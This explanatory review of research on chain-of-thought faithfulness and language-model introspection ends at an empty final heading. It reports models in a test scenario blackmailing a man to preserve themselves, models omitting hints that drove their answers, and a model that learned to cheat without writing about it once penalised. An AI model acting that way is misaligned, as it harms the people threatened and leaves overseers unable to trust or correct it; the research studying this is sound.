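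The model's dependence on its written reasoning varied greatly by subject. The reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, whereas reasoning raised its algebra score from 28% to 43%. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve its scores, so the benefit didn't come simply from extra computation. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which suggests that the wording didn't carry hidden information. On most tasks, larger models depended on their reasoning less than smaller ones did, perhaps because they could more often answer correctly without it.

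If a model gives the same answer after researchers cut its written reasoning, the reasoning wasn't necessary, but it may still have had an effect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still use that reasoning when it does write it out.

An edit to the reasoning can also fail to change a model's answer because it reads oddly in its new context. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which models can blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. When they inserted handwritten sentences discouraging blackmail into the reasoning, the sentences had almost no effect. They also had models rewrite the reasoning from the same point many times, and kept new sentences that expressed the same doubts. Some of these reduced the rate of blackmail to zero. Tests that insert mistakes may therefore understate how much a model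 depends on its reasoning, at least when it is making a decision.

Macar and colleagues used this method, called resampling, to measure the effect of individual sentences. They kept the text before a sentence, had the model write the rest 100 times, and compared the outcomes. Models often repeat an idea later after losing the sentence that first expressed it, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea was gone from the whole text. They measured the difference between the outcomes with this formula:

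> effect = sum over outcomes of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *q* is an outcome's probability with the sentence and *p* its probability without the idea. If removing a sentence raised the rate of blackmail from 50% to 53%, the effect would be 0.53 × ln(0.53/0.50) + 0.47 × ln(0.47/0.50), or about 0.002. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had similar effects, between 0.001 and 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects. *Thought Anchors* (2025) extends the method to measure one sentence's effect on another. If a later sentence appears in 90% of runs that keep an earlier one and 30% of runs that replace it, the effect is 0.6.

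Macar and colleagues' results support the conclusion that *writing about* self-preservation doesn't meaningfully drive the blackmail, but not their broader conclusion that self-preservation itself doesn't. If someone had stopped Ana from muttering "I can't face Ben", she would probably still have left, and her desire to avoid him would still have been the cause. To test whether the goal itself drives the blackmail, researchers would have to remove the threat to the model from the scenario, or intervene on the activations that represent it.

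### Inserting a different step

The insertion test can show whether a model's answer depends on the content of a particular written step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, applied it to puzzles with made-up names. For example, a model might read that Dax's brother is Wug and that Wug's teacher is Blick. Asked for the teacher of Dax's brother, it writes "Step 1: Wug", then "Step 2: Blick", and answers "Blick".

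The researchers then ran a version in which step 1 gave another name, such as Fep, and recorded the activations there. They inserted these where the model had written "Wug" in the original run. If the answer depends on what step 1 states, it should change to the name of Fep's teacher, which the model has also read. In a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the answer changed to the predicted name 76.9% of the time. Inserting the same activations at a random position produced that name only 11.3% of the time. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the answer changed as predicted 68% of the time on two-step puzzles but only 30% on six-step ones, so the smaller model's longer chains were much less closely tied to its answers.

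Editing the name in the text worked more often, in 88.2% of cases for the larger model. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane infer that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its steps. However, editing the text directly tests whether the answer depends on it. An insertion at one layer can miss part of the effect, because later tokens can still draw on the original name at the layers below. The real figure may therefore be closer to 88%, although these were small models and artificial puzzles.

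A chain of thought can lead models other than the one that wrote it to the same answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, gave five models the same reasoning text for medical calculations, after removing any statement of the answer. Agreement between the models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, and they also converged on wrong answers. This makes it plausible that the text also led the model that wrote it to its answer, but the experiment doesn't test this.

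*RFEval* (2026) counts a model's reasoning as faithful if it supports one position consistently and if changing it affects the reasoning or answer that follows. These conditions exclude empty or contradictory reasoning. But a hint could bias a model's argument towards a particular answer, and that argument could meet both conditions without mentioning the hint. Testing whether what follows depends on the written reasoning therefore can't replace testing whether the reasoning discloses what influenced it.

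### How often models mention a hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models several worked examples in which the right answer was always A. On new questions, the models then chose A more often and wrote plausible arguments for A without mentioning the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested newer models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

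The result depends on which text researchers read. Many models write a long chain of thought that users may not see, followed by a shorter visible answer. In Young's sample of cases where models had followed misleading hints, the model mentioned the hint only in its chain of thought 55.4% of the time and only in its visible answer 0.5% of the time. In another 11.8% of cases, it mentioned the hint in neither. Someone who read only the visible answers would have seen no mention of the hint in about two-thirds of cases.

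In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave 11 models questions that contained hints at wrong answers, across 5,788 trials. Without special instructions, the models mentioned the hint 20.7% of the time. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them.

The 20.7% includes hints that the models ignored, so it doesn't measure how often they disclose hints that affected their answers. In one trial, a tag in the question marked a wrong expansion of "GDP" as verified. The model gave the correct expansion and didn't mention the tag, but it had nothing to disclose if the tag didn't affect its answer. Across all three sets of instructions, models followed 1,281 hints and didn't mention 382 (30%) of them. Even that figure is hard to interpret, because one set of instructions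 told the models to report hints.

The 99.4% is also weak evidence that the models had deliberately kept quiet. The question was still in the conversation when Mehta asked about hints, so a model could find the hint then, whether or not it had influenced the answer. Models also tend to agree that there were hints. When told to look for hints in questions that contained none, they reported one 68.2% of the time. In another comparison, being told to look for hints reduced the models' accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and made them follow misleading hints more often.

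### Incomplete reasoning and false reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought can leave out a hint without being unfaithful. It may be incomplete rather than false, because a short text can't include everything that happened in a network. They offer three kinds of evidence for this.

They found that many chains of thought that failed to mention a hint still passed tests of dependence, more than half in some settings. The measurements don't conflict, because these texts affect the answer without disclosing the hint. Such texts belong in the top right of the table.

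They also had models answer the same question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the professor reached about 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for two others. Those models mostly didn't mention hints in the form of tags or symbols, however many times they tried. The models can sometimes mention the professor, but that doesn't make their other explanations more accurate.

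Finally, they separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. Suppose that a model gives B these probabilities:

| Question | Reasoning the model receives | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint, but not mentioning it | 35% |

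The direct effect is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points, and the effect through the reasoning is 35 − 10 = 25. With the professor hint, the three small models that Zaman and Srivastava tested showed a reliable effect through the reasoning on all three sets of questions. The program that checked whether texts mentioned the hint was inaccurate, but the dependence results remained when they excluded every text that contained the hint's words.

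Macar and colleagues show how such an effect can build up. They chose 40 questions on which the professor hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, along with the first sentence of that reasoning, then the first two, and so on. The probability of the hinted answer usually rose gradually as they added sentences. With the hint, models also wrote "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, 30% less frequently. The researchers call this nudged reasoning. They found similar effects when a model screened job applications. A candidate's name could change which considerations the model wrote about, such as whether the candidate was overqualified, and those considerations then affected its decision.

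The considerations in nudged reasoning help to produce the answer, so the reasoning isn't a sham. Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a cause differs from inventing one. But if the model would have answered C without the hint, someone who asks "Why B?" most needs to know about the hint. An explanation that omits it is incomplete, as Ana's would be if she had left only because Ben arrived but said that the room was getting crowded.

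### Carrying the one

To tell whether a model's explanation of its answer is false, and not just incomplete, we need to know how the network produced the answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and another that determined that it ends in 5, because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

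The model had presumably learned to add by practising on sums in its training text, and to explain addition from people's explanations of it. Nothing in that process required the explanation to match the method. People who give plausible but wrong accounts of their choices may be doing something similar, though they also remember making those choices.

The model's explanation is false of that sum, even as a higher-level description of the process. Such descriptions can be correct. For example, "adding the first two numbers" can correctly describe what many activations do. But if the model carries a 1, some state should represent the 1, and replacing it with a 0 should change the answer from 95 to 85. Combining a rough estimate with a last digit involves no such state. The explanation might be true on another occasion, if the model wrote out the carrying step by step before it answered and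 its answer depended on those steps.

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model a harder problem, multiplying the cosine of a large number by 5, and suggested that the answer was 4. The model couldn't work out the cosine. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the tracing showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to get this figure. The next step, 5 × 0.8 = 4, was correct, and the answer may well have depended on it. A test that changed 0.8 to 0.6 might therefore show that the answer depended strongly on the written reasoning, even though that reasoning misrepresents where the 0.8 came from.

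These are a few examples from one model, and the tracing method replaces parts of the network with simpler approximations. The examples show that a model can give a false account of its own calculation, but not how often this happens.

### Using explanations to predict answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much self-explanations reveal in a way that doesn't require tracing. If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who might have heart disease and who differed in no more than two respects. For each pair:

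1. the model gave an answer and an explanation for the first case;
2. other models, acting as predictors, saw the answer but not the explanation, and predicted the model's answer to the second case;
3. the predictors tried again after reading the explanation;
4. the researchers compared both predictions with the model's actual answer.

They call the improvement normalized simulatability gain:

> gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

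Suppose predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, which means the explanations removed 9 of the 30 mistakes the predictors would otherwise make in every 100 predictions.

All 18 models had positive gains, from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain across models was 42.8% for cases of possible diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Some models didn't always give the same answer to the same question, so even an ideal explanation couldn't achieve 100% with them.

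Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle can't have determined both choices, and the victims' sex apparently made the difference.

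An explanation can also improve predictions without being true. Suppose a model bases its diagnoses on chest pain but cites age in its explanations. If older patients in the data usually have more chest pain, the explanations will still help predictors. The researchers drew their second cases from real data to keep them realistic, but such features tend to be correlated in real data. An explanation might also help just by showing that the model was close to giving a different answer.

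Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would help as much as a model's own. They replaced each model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in every family. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models, where the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. For the Gemma 3 models, the gains were 35.0% and 33.2%.

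By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, only this advantage over an outsider is evidence of self-knowledge. The outsiders' explanations produced between 88% and 95% of the gain in each family, so most of the predictive value came from knowing what sort of reasons would support the answer. The remaining advantage is small but consistent. It might come from access to internal states, or from the same associations shaping both a model's answers and its explanations. Models wrote some of the explanations before the answers, so those explanations may also have helped cause the answers.

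### Training models to explain themselves

Nobody has a list of correct explanations to train a model on, because what influences one model may not influence another. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) built approximate explanations from each model's own behaviour in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. They blanked out each word of a sentence in turn and measured how far this lowered the probability of the model's answer. For example, a model might give a 95% probability that "I hate waking up early" is negative, but only 40% without "hate". They would then train it to name "hate" as the most important word.

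The researchers also trained models to rewrite a sentence so that their own answer would change, and scored them by how often the answer changed. One model's score rose from 0.303 to 0.595 on the task of judging whether a text was positive or negative, but fell from 0.243 to 0.192 on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Training on one style of explanation also improved the others.

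Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used rewards instead in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. In their example, a model is told that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If "secretly" is added, it might answer that Jordan wanted to take the credit. Training rewards the model for mentioning "secretly" in its explanation if the word changed its answer, and for leaving it out if it didn't. Without the second reward, a model could succeed by mentioning everything, much as Mehta's models reported hints that weren't there.

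The correlation between what influenced the models and what they mentioned rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. The researchers had first trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an added word had changed their decision. The models became good at this but still didn't mention the influential words when they explained their decisions, so knowing what affected an answer is a separate skill from disclosing it.

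The trained models did well on new sets of questions. They did much worse when the kind of influence was new, such as when a model trained on random words was tested with a user's opinion, and only one of the two models showed any transfer. So a developer who trained a model to mention professors' opinions couldn't assume that it would also mention the influence of an applicant's name.

### Whether the tests are good enough

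Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. Models can give different answers to the same question, and even removing a comma can change an answer, so a change after an edit may have nothing to do with the edit's meaning. Asking for an explanation can also affect the decision. Finally, a model may rely on what it learned in training instead of the input, so deleting the words cited in its explanation will have no effect.

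Researchers can handle most of the variation by running each version many times, as Macar and colleagues did, and by comparing meaningful edits with trivial ones. The point about ignored input counts more against the explanation than against the test, because a model that would have given the same answer without the words it cites probably didn't need them, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. It is harder to prevent edits from making a text so unnatural that the model refuses to answer or responds to the oddity.

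Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers should also judge explanations by whether people can act on them, but they accept that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation. For example, if a model refuses someone a loan and cites their debts, that person can use the explanation only if paying off the debts would change the decision.

Anthropic wrote in the system card it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Mayne and colleagues, who quote this, explain that tests based on misleading hints become less informative as fewer models are misled by them. If a model ignores every hint, researchers can't see whether it would have disclosed using one.

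Developers can still monitor chains of thought for misconduct. For that purpose, whether the model needs the written reasoning to do the task matters more than whether the reasoning discloses everything behind the answer. If a model can't do a task without writing down its plan, someone who reads the text has a good chance of seeing the plan, even if the text omits why the model adopted it. However, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that when they penalised a model during training for writing about cheating, it eventually learned to cheat without writing about it.

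### What the four positions make of the results

Realists can treat the model's claim that it carried the one as a false report about a real process. The puzzles with made-up names fit their view even better. Researchers can replace each written step separately, and the answer usually changes to fit the new content, much as Fodor would expect of a sentence in the head. But these steps are written text, and it doesn't follow that the network has a belief corresponding to each one.

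Interpretivists can accept simulatability gain as close to what they care about, since it measures prediction. They would reject GPT-5.2's principle because it failed to predict the next case. Frankish's superbeliefs, which are commitments to use a claim as a premise, also resemble the steps in a chain of thought that later steps rely on. The addition case is harder for interpretivists, because "it carries the one" correctly predicts that the model will answer 95 even if the model doesn't carry. They would have to look at the model's mistakes. Forgetting to carry gives 85, whereas a poor estimate of the total could just as easily give 105.

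Non-causalists who treat stated reasons as commitments care mainly that GPT-5.2 broke its own principle. In their view, a speaker who invokes a rule against active measures should follow it in the next case or withdraw it, whatever caused the first answer. But the model was given the two cases separately, so it had no record of a commitment to keep.

An eliminativist would cite the addition case as an example of a familiar description that matched nothing in the mechanism. But the description that replaced it still refers to what the network's states represent, namely a rough total and a last digit. So the case gives more support to Churchland's expectation that familiar categories will fail than to Stich's proposal to do without content.

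### Measuring both properties together

The existing experiments mostly measure dependence in one set of cases and disclosure in another. Researchers could measure both on the same questions. They could start with 200 questions on which a hint that a professor favors B often changes a model's answer to B, and run the model on each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. To measure how much of the hint's effect passes through the written reasoning, they could then give the model the question without the hint but with reasoning it wrote when the hint was present. They could also change the facts the model cites, one at a time, and measure how much each change affects its answer.

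Researchers could use the results to grade an explanation instead of calling it true or false. Suppose the hint raises the rate of B from 20% to 80%, and changing the cited fact lowers it only from 80% to 75%. An explanation that mentions only the fact would then include a real influence but omit a much larger one. Researchers could also ask the model to estimate these effects and compare its estimates with an observer's, as in the proposed test with pairs of flats.

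They could also test whether the professor's opinion serves as a reason or affects the answer more in the way that tiredness makes Ana impatient. Suppose the question adds that this professor is nearly always wrong about the subject. If the model treats the opinion as evidence, it should become less likely to answer B. If it still moves towards B, the mention of B is probably affecting the answer without serving as evidence for it.

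## Whether language models can report their own internal states and goals

A chatbot may write that it is unsure, that it wants to help, or that a long task is frustrating. It could have learned to write such sentences, like reports of conscious experience, from its training text alone, so researchers have tried to find out whether any of these reports depend on the states they describe.

### What makes a report introspective

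Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan proposed a minimal definition in 2025. A model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism, and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asks for more. He sets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the report is true.
- Grounding: the report depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a neural network only because training taught it to is accurate but not grounded.
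- Internality: the state's influence on the report doesn't pass through text the model has already written. A model that sees it keeps mentioning bread, and concludes that it has bread on its mind, fails this test.
- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state, and doesn't just turn the state into words.

Suppose researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as answers to that question usually do, and then write "love" because of the push. The sentence is true, but nothing in the model represented that it was thinking about love until it had finished the sentence.

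Lindsey looks for indirect evidence of such representations by asking questions that a model can't answer just by putting the state into words, such as whether it notices an unexpected thought. Pushing the model towards "love" doesn't obviously make it more likely to answer "yes" to that question.

### Injecting a concept

To check a model's report, researchers need to know what state the model is in. Lindsey solves this by creating the state himself, a method he calls concept injection. Researchers who use it:

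1. run the model on text that involves a concept and on comparison text that doesn't, and record the activations at one layer;
2. subtract the second set of activations from the first, which leaves a pattern for the concept;
3. start a new conversation and tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its activations;
4. multiply the pattern by a chosen strength and add it to the activations at that layer, starting just before the question;
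5. ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about;
6. repeat the conversation without an injection, to count false alarms.

In one trial, Lindsey took the difference between Claude Opus 4.1's activations on text in capital letters and on ordinary text, and injected it into the model. The model replied that it noticed an injected thought, which it connected with loudness or shouting. It said this before it had written anything unusual, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own words.

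At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. At these rates, a report of an injection is much more reliable than a denial. In 100 conversations with an injection and 100 without, a model would make 20 reports, all correct, and 180 denials, 80 of them wrong. Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm". He also warns that models may invent the details they add, such as describing the thought as "overly intense".

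In another experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. In its next turn, the model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so the model's claim depended on its earlier activations.

The model still hadn't chosen the word. Like the people in Wegner and Wheatley's pointer experiment, it may have inferred an intention from a matching thought that came first.

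### The experiment on open models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large, openly available models, using 821 concepts. At the best layer, a Qwen model reported an injection 53.9% of the time and a Llama model 31.7%, excluding incoherent replies. Neither reported an injection in the control trials, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama at any layer.

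The ability to detect injections seems to come from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies, one of them marked as better. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a Gemma model that had only learned to predict text reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo, has public copies from each stage of its training. The earliest copy that could distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one was the copy released after preference training.

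This fits an objection in *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs* that a system predicting other people's text gains nothing by introspecting. But models also go through later training, and the ability appeared then. It isn't obvious why training that compares replies should produce it.

Later training may also hide the ability by teaching models to deny that they have thoughts. In the trained Gemma model, removing the activation direction linked to refusing requests raised the detection rate for injections from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%.

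In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can detect an injection after it has ended. A model stores some of its computations for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. The researchers injected a concept into a smaller Qwen model only while it processed the first turn, whose text was fixed. They then stopped the injection and asked the model about it. The text contained no evidence of the injection, and nothing was still altering the model's activations.

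When they only asked the question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. When they first gave the model a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. Weighting trials with and without an injection equally, this gives an accuracy of (39.9 + 99.2)/2, or about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The document may have helped for some reason other than teaching the model how to introspect. Meaningless filler text raised accuracy to 84% when the researchers asked a vaguer question about whether some concept seemed especially salient. In a Llama model, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Injections also made the Qwen model more likely to answer "yes" to questions that confuse it, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In some conditions this effect was larger than on the question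 about injection, so part of the result may reflect how the model answers when it is uncertain.

The researchers also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits of information. Under the best instructions, the activations near the end of the network carried 1.66 bits about the injected concept. Reading the concept from these activations nearly always worked for "programming" but never for "cats" or "bread". Much of this information faded in the last few layers, so the model's answers revealed less than those earlier activations did.

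### Causal bypassing

Suppose Ana's sister tells her, "You can't stand Ben." The remark might lead Ana to dislike Ben and to say she can't stand him. If she later came to like him, she might keep saying it out of habit. Her statement would have been true while she disliked him, but it would never have depended on that dislike.

*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* uses the term "causal bypassing" for cases where researchers change a state in a model and the change leads to an accurate report by a route that doesn't pass through that state. For example, a hint may change a model's answer and separately cause the model to mention the hint. Similarly, injecting the concept of bread into a model makes it more likely to write about bread, so its naming of bread is weak evidence of introspection.

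A model's report that an injection took place seems to be better evidence, because the pattern for "bread" has nothing to do with injections. But the authors later added a note that even such a report might not avoid the problem. Injections are crude and may have unintended effects, such as making "yes" more probable.

The Gemma experiments count against the simplest version of that worry. If a pattern led to detection just by pushing the model towards "yes", the opposite pattern should push it towards "no". The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, subtracted one concept's pattern from the other's, and injected the difference and its opposite separately. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported an injection both times.

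Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, avoided yes-or-no questions. They gave models a text with ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none", and the researchers scored only the first token of its answer. If injecting "bread" at the sixth token only made the model more likely to say "yes" or mention bread, it's hard to see why it would answer "6".

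Three models named the right token 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten, but the researchers had selected the concepts these models located best. The models also named a token in 11% to 37% of trials with no injection, a far higher rate of false alarms than Claude's.

Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible, focusing on attention heads, which let the computation for one token use information from other tokens. In each model they found 32 "gate heads" that influence whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two "router heads" that help select which position it reports. When they combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one token with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another, the model usually reported the position from the router heads' run. When they set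 the gate heads to their values from a run without an injection, the model mostly answered "none", even if the router heads still carried the position.

So these reports do depend on internal changes, at least in an artificial task. This doesn't show that a model's reports about states that arise in ordinary use also depend on those states.

### Detecting that something is wrong

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something unusual has happened inside them without detecting what it is. Of the Qwen model's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", whatever concept the researchers had injected. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct guesses came after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, the model detected the injection about as often, but at the middle and later layers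 it mentioned the right concept much less often.

On this account, a model first detects an anomaly and then guesses which concept was injected. Its guess is more likely to be right if the injection is still pushing its words towards that concept as it writes, as in the "love" example. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may notice a change in themselves and then make up a plausible explanation.

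The Gemma experiments suggest how such a mechanism could work. Different concepts activate different components soon after the injection, but these all suppress the same later components, which otherwise make the model answer "no". The answer can then depend on whether a concept was injected but not on which one.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection, provided the report depends on the internal change and isn't just the change turned into words. That seems right if the report is only that something has changed. Such a report can be useful even if it doesn't identify the change, but someone who wants to know a model's goals needs to know their content.

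In a more damaging control, Lederman and Mahowald asked the Qwen model whether *another* model had received an injection, which it had no way to detect. At many layers, it reported an injection in the other model as often as in itself. Even at layers where it reported them less often in the other model, injections made it agree with strange claims. At one setting, it reported 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of trials it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

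At those layers the model reported its own injections more often than any of these, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it has some real ability to detect them. They had previously argued that the model had direct access to its own states because its detection rates differed between questions about itself and questions about the other model. They lost confidence in that argument when longer questions about the model itself produced detection rates as low as the questions about the other model.

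### States that a model doesn't report

Other researchers have looked for internal states that affect a model's behaviour but never appear in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a model with an injected pattern for pain. The pattern changed the model's behaviour, and researchers could read it from the activations where the answer formed. They could also train the model to name it without error. But however they asked, the model reported pain at most 2.2 percentage points more often than in matched controls.

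*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found a different mistake in models that process images as well as text. When given a real picture, a model often reported an injected concept as something it saw in the picture. When researchers replaced the picture's activations with those for a plain grey image at an early enough layer, the model correctly reported the concept as a thought.

A model may be able to express only some of its states in words. Gurnee and colleagues investigated in 2026 which of a model's representations it can verbalise. In the Gemma experiments, concepts that were easier for the model to put into words tended to have patterns more like those it detected, with a correlation of about 0.6, which suggests that verbalising and detection are related. So if a model doesn't mention a goal, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't have the goal.

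### Reports of trained preferences

Researchers can use fine-tuning, instead of injecting a preference, to test whether a model can report its preferences. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on choices that favoured risk, without including any description of that tendency. The models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked about themselves without being given examples.

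Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between options such as flats according to randomly chosen weights for features like natural light and quiet. When asked how much weight they gave each feature, the models gave answers that roughly matched the weights inferred from their choices. Because the weights were random, an outsider couldn't have guessed them by thinking about what people usually want in a flat. So by Nisbett and Wilson's standard, these reports are some evidence of self-knowledge.

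But the preference may still not cause the model's reports about it. Training a model to take risks might also store the information that it takes risks, and the model might output that information even if the preference disappeared. Betley and colleagues acknowledged that the preference and the report might be "two different effects of the same training data".

Models' reports of their trained tendencies may also work differently from their reports of injected concepts. Bozoukov and colleagues found that a pattern specific to a trained tendency can capture a model's ability to describe that tendency. By contrast, a model's ability to detect an injected concept seems to depend little on which concept it is. Lederman and Mahowald accept that their account of this detection may not extend to a model's knowledge of its preferences.

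### Reports that follow the wording

A model's reports can also change when the situation it is reporting on stays the same. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) asked four models to submit data to a program that rejected every submission, each time for a new reason. With each action, the models had to describe their current state and rate how unpleasant it was, from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress").

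The models could also use a tool described as clearing "processing strain" and resetting them to a neutral state, but it only returned a message saying that the reset was complete. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, went from "frustrated" and a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" and a rating of 3. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. The soothing description produced the full effect even when the message was neutral, and telling the models to ignore such language didn't reliably prevent it.

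The models chose when to use the tool, so they may have used it when their ratings were unusually high and would have fallen anyway. The neutral tool doesn't completely rule this out, since a model under strain has less reason to check the system's status.

The experiment held the task fixed, but not necessarily the models' internal states. People can feel less pain after taking a pill that contains no medicine, and they may be telling the truth when they say so. Szeider acknowledges that the description of the tool might have changed something in the models in a similar way. He concludes only that such ratings don't show how a task is going. To learn more, researchers would have to find activations that predict the ratings and test whether the tool's description changes those activations too.

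A model's reports of its goals might also depend on how things are described to it. If describing a tool as soothing can lower its reported distress, describing a task as charitable might raise its reported wish to help, even if its behavior stayed the same.

### Translating activations into English

Instead of asking a model about itself, researchers can train a second network to describe its activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this with two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives the activations for one token and writes a short description. The second sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activations. The researchers train both copies to make the reproduction as close as possible to the original, and measure their success with this formula:

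> fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

If the average squared error is 3 and the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 10, the fraction explained is 0.7. The trained networks reached fractions between 0.6 and 0.8.

They tried the method on the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit, using Claude Opus 4.6. The description of the model's activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then converted both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's own activations at that point. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the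 time, and some of the new lines were odd.

The descriptions also contain false claims. For example, when a text mentioned a dynasty, a description might name a king who wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and check their conclusions by other methods.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a description can succeed by this measure without being true. In an example adapted from the philosopher Keith Donnellan, Ana tells her friend that Ben is the man drinking a martini. The friend may find Ben even if his glass contains water. Similarly, the second network may reproduce the activations from a description that is wrong about what they do, as long as it picks them out.

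They are right about what the training rewards, but editing a description is a separate test. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description made the model rhyme with "mouse", which would have been unlikely if "rabbit" had only been a label for those activations. So the words seem to match part of the activations' effect on the output.

The edits are weaker evidence about beliefs. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a description to say that even numbers would be penalised instead of rewarded, and the model's choices changed accordingly. They took the description to reveal a belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may have worked like a new instruction in the prompt. The activations affected the choice, but they might represent an instruction or a tendency to produce certain numbers rather than a belief.

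They make a similar point about descriptions of a model as suspecting that it is being tested. Such descriptions appear more often when researchers are testing the model, but the activations might only encode that the prompt looks artificial.

The copy that writes the descriptions has had its own training, so its text isn't the original model's report about itself. Researchers could still use the text to check such reports. If a model denies having a goal that keeps appearing in the descriptions, they have a reason to look for that goal by intervening on the model's activations.

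### Whether introspection needs a subject

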